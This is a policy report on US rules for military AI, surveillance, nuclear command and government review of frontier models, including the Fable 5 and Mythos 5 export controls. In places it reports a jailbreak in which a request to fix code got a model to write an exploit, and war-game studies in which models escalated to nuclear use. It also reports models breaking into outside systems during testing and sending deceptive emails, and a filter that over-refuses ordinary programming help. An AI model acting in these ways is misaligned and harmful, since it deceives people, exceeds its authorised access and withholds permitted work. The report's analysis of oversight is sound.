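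The limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract applies only where existing rules require human control. The directive requires human judgment rather than control, so the limit may prohibit very little.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area the commander intended, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

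The exemptions are broad, as these examples show.

| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a radar station an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Supervised autonomous weapon for local defence | No |
| A jammer that finds and disables enemy drones without destroying them | Autonomous, but non-lethal and used against equipment | No |
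| A drone that hunts for any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Software that chooses which enemy computers to attack | Outside the directive, which excludes cyber weapons | No |
| A language model that ranks possible targets for an officer | Probably semi-autonomous, or not a weapon system at all | Probably not |

Weapons in the first three rows still need testing and legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", although Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

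Outsiders cannot tell how often officials have approved or refused a weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process. Congress is supposed to receive an annual report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029.

### When a language model picks the targets

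Suppose an officer asks a model to read drone footage and intercepted radio messages and list the 80 vehicles most worth attacking tonight. The officer approves each one, and drones attack them. Under the directive, the officer has selected the targets, so the drones count as semi-autonomous and do not need senior review. The definition lets software suggest and prioritise targets as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. The classification does not depend on how long the officer spends on the list, so it would still apply if he spent 20 seconds on each vehicle and finished in less than half an hour.

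CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. The words "select and engage" already fit such software, but people still tend to read them as describing a drone or a missile. CSIS wants the Pentagon to define an autonomous weapon as "any agent", including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would clearly cover a model that sends drones to attack without human approval. It would not help when a hurried officer approves the targets, because a person is still approving each one.

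The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The directive could then cover too much, since a model that schedules fuel deliveries also helps to plan an attack. A narrower rule could apply only to software that proposes particular people or places to strike.

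The directive's testing rules are also a poor fit for language models. Testers are supposed to examine each new "operating state" of a weapon after a change, but a model that accepts any instruction in English has no fixed list of states. Staff who work with the technology must also be able to explain it, but the government argued in its case against Anthropic that nobody can fully inspect how a model works.

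If a change to a weapon's algorithms takes the weapon outside its original approval, it requires a new senior review, which would be hard to complete within Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models. The Pentagon's testing office may also have less money for this work. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

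### The overdue revision and the new command

In NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), Trump ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one privately, but it would then have to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain its reasons.

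In his letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego explains why a rushed update could harm even a military that puts speed first. Autonomous weapons might kill American troops, and an accident could lead an ally to restrict US bases or flights over its territory. That would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would put the review process into law and require both a way for operators to stop a weapon and records of how it selected its targets. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass.

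Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). One reason is that most drones depend on a radio link to a human operator, and an enemy can jam that link.

The command does not fully exist yet. Its planners aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The announcement does not change Directive 3000.09, but if the command succeeds, the same few officials could have many more weapons to review.

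### Surveillance of Americans

NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so older rules determine what is allowed. The main ones are:

- *The Fourth Amendment* prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company.
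- *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* of 1978 generally requires a special court's approval before agencies wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes.
- *Executive Order 12333*, from 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Pentagon's are in a 2016 manual.
- *The Privacy Act* of 1974 restricts records of how Americans exercise rights such as free speech and assembly, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement.
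- *The Posse Comitatus Act* generally stops the armed forces from enforcing civilian law. It limits what soldiers may do more than what they may know.

None of these clearly prevents an agency from buying data. Many phone apps record their users' locations, and brokers sell the records. The Pentagon's manual counts information that the public can buy as "publicly available". In *Carpenter*, police had demanded the records, not bought them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for purchases. Critics reply that the records reveal just as much about a person whether the government demands them or buys them.

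AI makes this dispute more important because the work of analyzing bought data used to limit what agencies could learn from it. A Navy counterintelligence unit that thinks someone is watching a submarine base might, for example, buy a year of location records for 50,000 phones that have been nearby. The records contain no names, but a phone that is at one house every night and at a school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house.

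If an analyst needs two hours to identify each phone's owner, identifying all 50,000 would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. The unit would therefore look only at phones with suspicious movements. A model with access to property records could try to identify every owner. It could also work out where they worship, which clinics they visit and who joined a protest outside the base.

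The Pentagon reads the law as allowing the unit to buy the data and look for phones that repeatedly circled the base at night, because counterintelligence is an authorised purpose. The wiretapping law does not normally apply, since nobody has intercepted a message. The manual calls for extra safeguards when a collection holds a lot of sensitive information about Americans. Using the data to list the protesters would be much harder to defend under the Privacy Act. Both searches use the same data and model, so an auditor could tell them apart only by reading the questions people typed.

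A term that required only lawful use would permit the first search. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans would probably have ruled out identifying all 50,000 owners. OpenAI's later wording on bought data might also rule it out, although the unit could argue that it was looking for foreign spies and not "intentionally" watching Americans.

The best argument for letting the Navy use this data is that foreign spies can also buy it and use it to follow sailors home. A ban on Navy purchases would not stop them. This threat justifies searching for suspicious phones, but not keeping profiles of everyone else. Congress could allow the purchases but require an agency to have a specific reason before it identifies a phone's owner.

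The House voted in April 2024 to require court approval for many government purchases of personal data, but the Senate did not pass the bill. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed barring the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The Senate committee chose language for its defence bill that is less specific on this subject than rival Democratic proposals, according to Liang.

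### Decisions to use nuclear weapons

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no law requires anyone else to agree. The rules on AI therefore concern the information he receives and the steps for carrying out his order.

| Commitment | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | An earlier President's policy, which Trump is free to replace |
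| The framework that accompanied NSM-25 | Much the same rule, as a prohibition on agencies | Rescinded with NSM-25 in June 2026 |
| The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions | Still law, but a statement of policy without a penalty |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Never legally binding; it is unclear whether Trump considers himself held to it |
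| The Senate committee's 2027 defence bill | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A June 2026 proposal |

In the Biden–Xi statement, the two leaders publicly agreed on this point for the first time. They did not define "control" or agree on any way to check each other's compliance.

The Senate committee's ban is an outright prohibition, so it would be stronger than the 2025 act, but it is narrower than Biden's policy. If a model combined radar and satellite warnings into a summary for a President who had ten minutes to decide, the ban would not apply, because a person would still make the decision. Biden's wording also covered actions critical to informing the President, so it would have required a person to check the summary. The committee also left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

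The information behind a launch order matters as much as the order itself. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. That expectation gave him a reason to doubt the computer that was independent of its output. A President reading a fluent summary of sensor data might have no such reason.

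The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Slotkin's office of her bill to ban AI from nuclear launches, argues that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI. On that view, better models would not weaken the case for a ban.

### Is a responsible commander enough?

Trump's NSPM-11 relies heavily on the accountability of commanders, and there is a good case for this. An officer who could be punished for an unlawful strike has a reason to check the machine's work, and the military can't punish a model. But accountability prevents a mistake only if the commander can notice it in time to stop it.

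In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The operators could have held fire, but they had very little time and no strong reason to doubt the classification. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised air defences like the Patriot from senior review.

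Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training helps, although the participants were members of the public, not military officers.

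A randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) is less encouraging about training. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, access to a language model's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the other half. Many missed the errors despite their expertise and training, though reading case notes is different from making decisions in combat.

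Evidence from real operations is thinner and more disputed. Small Wars Journal cites an account by a writer named Baker, who blames outdated information in the Maven targeting system for a strike on a school in Iran. The building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker faults the people who failed to update the database and those who made the system so fast. An officer approving the target could have followed procedure and still had no way to see that the entry was ten years old.

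Emil Michael said that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI", which suggests that a human rather than AI made the error. Democratic lawmakers have since asked the Pentagon about possible AI mistakes in military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

The kind of advice a model tends to give matters if commanders tend to follow it. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of countries in simulated crises and found that all five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on foreign-policy scenarios and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave less escalatory advice than some of the others. An agency that switches vendors could therefore get more aggressive advice without intending to.

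Newer models have not clearly become more cautious. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing.

These results do not show that a model would advise a real President to use nuclear weapons. The models were playing a game, and the rules and instructions can change how they play. People escalate in war games too. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. None of these studies tested the arrangement the Pentagon relies on,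 in which a model advises an officer who is free to disagree.

The Pentagon could test that itself by planting bad recommendations in exercises, counting how many the officers catch, and repeating the exercise whenever the model changes. Officers would still be unable to prevent some failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system, because they depend on what its designers let the operator see and stop. Officials who buy and approve these systems should therefore share responsibility with the commanders who use them.

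## Government review of new models before release

The government examines some frontier models before their public release, whether or not any agency plans to buy them. No statute authorizes officials to approve or reject a new AI model, so the Biden and Trump administrations have relied on voluntary agreements and, for 18 days in June 2026, on export law.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

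In July 2023, Biden announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the commitments involved outside checks on the companies' systems, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that nobody had specified who would do them. Three months later, in Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests.

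The department's AI Safety Institute also ran its own tests. In August 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on "AI safety research, testing, and evaluation", Wccftech reported. The agreements gave its staff access to major new models before release, but the institute could not delay a release. In such tests, evaluators try to get dangerous help from a model, such as instructions for breaking into a computer network, and tell the developer what they find.

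When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended the reporting requirement but left the agreements in place. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. On 5 May 2026, several more leading developers agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the consultancy EY.

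By then, the administration was considering something stronger. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so Hassett's idea, taken literally, would have made licensing compulsory for new models.

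### The May draft and the order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Newsday reported that Trump worried about weakening the country's technological lead.

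The draft, which Politico published the next day, would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release, according to PPC Land. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the change as a concession to industry. It was probably the only large change, since Pompilio (2026) found the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. Both versions disclaimed any licensing power, as Tech Policy Press notes. Even so, developers release new models every few months, so a 90-day wait could have used up much of a model's time as the best on the market.

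In the order, Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a review process with these parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold on the benchmark. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes it and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
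3. A developer may ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

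The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected power companies and banks on 1 March and to everyone else three weeks later, the government could have it from 30 January, 51 days before the public does. News reports that describe a 30-day review before public release therefore understate how long the process could take.

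A benchmark for cyber skills might count how many of 100 programs with hidden flaws a model can break into without help. If the government published the programs, developers could train their models on them, and hostile states could learn which attacks worry the NSA. But a secret threshold makes it hard for a company to predict whether its next model will be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", although most people who build models lack security clearances.

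The order also leaves out dangers unrelated to hacking. A model that is poor at cyberattacks but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not be covered. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but it has only a small role under the order. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, along with other bodies.

Trump did not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming during its 30 days. Officials could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the order gives them no power to make it wait. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

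### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before officials had designed the review process. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

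At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and their report had reached the government. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting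 export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that "by all accounts" the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

The government may have been less worried about this jailbreak than about a later one. An official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On that reasoning, a minor jailbreak within three days of launch suggested that a serious one might follow before the agencies were ready. The same official said the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

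The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. A government and a company could therefore disagree about the same report if the government cared most about ease of use and the company cared most about added capability.

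### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented.

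The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

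The second ground does not fit a worldwide rule. It could justify keeping Fable from a Russian intelligence officer, but it is hard to see how it applies to a Canadian accountant. The first ground is not tied to particular countries, but it still requires an export, and answering a user's question may not count as one.

The user never gets the model's weights, which stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the regulations treat an export to a foreign national inside the United States as a "release" of technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. In 2016, the department said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

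The government's best reply is that a foreign company could obtain some of the technology without receiving any files, by training its own model on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. However, engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from its executable version, and the regulations still do not count giving the executable version to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The possibility that someone could copy a technology with a lot of work has not normally been enough to make providing access an export.

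Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, under which a model's answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This might cover an answer with working code for a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not individual answers, so he would have needed a different one to rely on this theory.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls itself a week later. The department's legal position was weak, but that mattered little in the short run, because a company that defies an export order before a judge rules on whether it is lawful risks criminal penalties.

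### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of companies and federal agencies at more than 100. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

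In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on how to release current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these obligations or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power.

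Fable returned with an extra filter that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests for ordinary programming help more often. Security staff who wanted Fable to find flaws in their own software had already complained that it refused too many requests, so the settlement made the model somewhat less useful for defence.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was awkward for the administration, which had disclaimed any preclearance requirement in an order four weeks earlier.

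### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. If the official who described the approach to Anthropic was referring to the days before 9 June, the government had already made such a request, and OpenAI was only the first company to agree to one.

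OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes a report that officials would approve customers case by case. Nobody published the criteria for approval. The administration reportedly wanted US intelligence agencies to find threats before hostile governments could use the model.

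OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including developers and businesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his post about the limited launch with the words "Bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

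The delay lasted about 12 days. OpenAI's lawyers could have advised that the company was free to ignore the request, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models three days after launching them. Refusing would have risked a second letter from Lutnick.

### The framework that companies have seen and the public has not

On 4 August, officials presented the finished voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Outsiders know about the framework from people familiar with the briefing.

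By these accounts, the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. One person said the government had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies review each model together. They want the model when it is nearly ready for launch, and they keep it in a high-security environment where the developer's staff have limited access.

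Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This spares their developers a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. Covering open-weight models may be impractical, since a Chinese company is unlikely to submit a model to the NSA, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

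A review that starts with a nearly finished model would come too late to prevent incidents during earlier testing. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during testing. Some of the OpenAI agents involved ran on an unreleased model. The limits on staff access could still help during the review itself.

Government testing has risks too. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. US agencies that want to measure a model's full cyber capabilities may have to take similar risks, so they need strong controls on their own test networks.

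On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's test questions secret. The case is weaker for withholding the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the method of choosing trusted partners, particularly when the companies already know them and could gain an advantage over rivals that do not.

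### Is this licensing?

In a licensing system, the law prohibits an activity unless an official has approved it. An applicant can usually find out what standards to meet, is entitled to a decision, and can challenge a refusal. Anyone who goes ahead without a licence faces a penalty. Critics of the Trump administration use "de facto licensing" to describe a looser arrangement, in which the law does not require approval but companies wait for it because they expect officials to punish them otherwise.

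| Case | Did the law require approval? | Did the company wait for it? | What followed, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests since 2024 | No | There was no approval to wait for | Nothing |
| Launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | No | No, despite a reported request to pause | Export controls three days later |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Yes for foreign users, if the Commerce Department read the law correctly | Yes | Criminal penalties for defying the order |
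| GPT-5.6, June and July | No | Yes | Unknown, because OpenAI complied |
| Framework of August | No | Not publicly known | Unknown, but Lutnick kept the right to restore controls on Anthropic's models |

The export controls were a real licensing requirement while they lasted, and the GPT-5.6 release fits the looser definition of licensing well. The case for calling the system licensing is weaker for the period since August. Companies may now submit models because they find the tests useful or because they fear another letter, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell which. The clearest evidence that submission is voluntary would be a developer launching a covered model against the government's wishes and suffering no consequences.

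The administration's case rests partly on the text of the order, which makes participation voluntary throughout. Vice President JD Vance has praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration can also point out that both restrictions ended within three weeks, and that officials had reason to worry about models that can write working cyberattacks. BGR considered the voluntary framework "a workable starting point", though its analysis came out before the export controls.

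The disclaimer in section 3(c) protects companies less than it seems to. Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing, so the sentence limits what officials can do under the order but not under export law. Lutnick therefore did not violate the order on 12 June. An article in Just Security soon after the signing predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a plausible statutory basis. Lutnick cited a statute, though a doubtful one, and the controls lasted until he chose to lift them.

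On the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects mainly to the power this gives one President. In its hypothetical example, he secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, which is possible because nobody outside knows how officials choose trusted partners. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a President may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but it calls for Congress to grant that power, with disclosure and review by the courts.

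On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, published an early version of the licensing argument. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expects the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, warns that later administrations will inherit any "choke point" and use it for political ends. The institute proposes that companies share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new legal powers.

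Some critics want the review to be compulsory. The *Just Security* article that recalled Hassett's remark calls the benchmark a good foundation but says the administration weakened it by refusing to make the review binding. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, agrees that companies should not decide alone which risks the public must accept, but calls what happened to Fable the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

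These groups disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release, but they mostly make the same complaint about June, which is that Anthropic had no published standard to meet. A licensing system with published standards restrains officials as well as companies, because a developer that passed the tests could demand its licence and a judge could ask why an official had refused. Anthropic already had a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Without a standard, neither Anthropic nor the government could show that the company was being treated like any other.

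Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, described the episode on LinkedIn as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a temporary control under export law, specifying which technical features make a model subject to licensing. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, but the rule would still face the argument that answering a prompt is not an export.

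### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a different kind of agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies mainly check themselves. It followed the summer's hacking incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the government's cloud computing, did not sign.

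The Accord has four layers:

- *Internal controls* monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- *An independent external auditor* or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
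- *A committee of independent board members* receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model in training escapes its test environment and enters another company's network, the controls should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should notice if the team misses the problem or keeps quiet about it. The board committee can then overrule managers who would rather launch on time than fix the fault. Each layer helps only if the people in it are willing to expose failures in the layer below, even when this embarrasses those responsible.

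The Accord covers more risks than the June order and starts earlier in a model's development, so it fits the summer's incidents better. But under its four layers, the reports go to the company's board, not the government. The auditor also works for the company it audits. Financial auditors do too, but they check accounts against standards the company did not write, and they can face penalties for negligence. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which do not yet exist.

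The Accord creates no legal duties, but its text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

A signatory that lied about its compliance, for example by falsely advertising a clean audit, might still face legal trouble because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that openly stopped taking part would probably face only criticism.

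Trump also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Five days later, he announced the task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The Accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed.

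| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a committee of independent directors review compliance |

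The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may at first have little to check beyond a company's plans. They could use that month to help make the standards testable, but they might then be reluctant to criticize rules they helped write. The companies have not agreed on a date to finish the audits. Even the board meeting is only a goal, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

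Outsiders should be able to check some of this in January. A company can easily name its auditor and publish its plan for safety controls without revealing much that a rival could use. From the names, outsiders could tell whether the companies chose firms with the expertise to test a frontier model or firms that mainly review paperwork. It will take longer to learn whether any auditor can delay a launch, because the Accord leaves that decision to the company.

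## How allies take part and are affected

Allied governments have no formal say in US rules on frontier models, but the rules affect them because they share intelligence with US agencies, fight alongside the US military, and test and buy American models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, he made no exception for allies, so for nearly three weeks the restrictions applied to British cyber-defence officers just as they did to Russian intelligence officers.

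### Intelligence and joint defence projects

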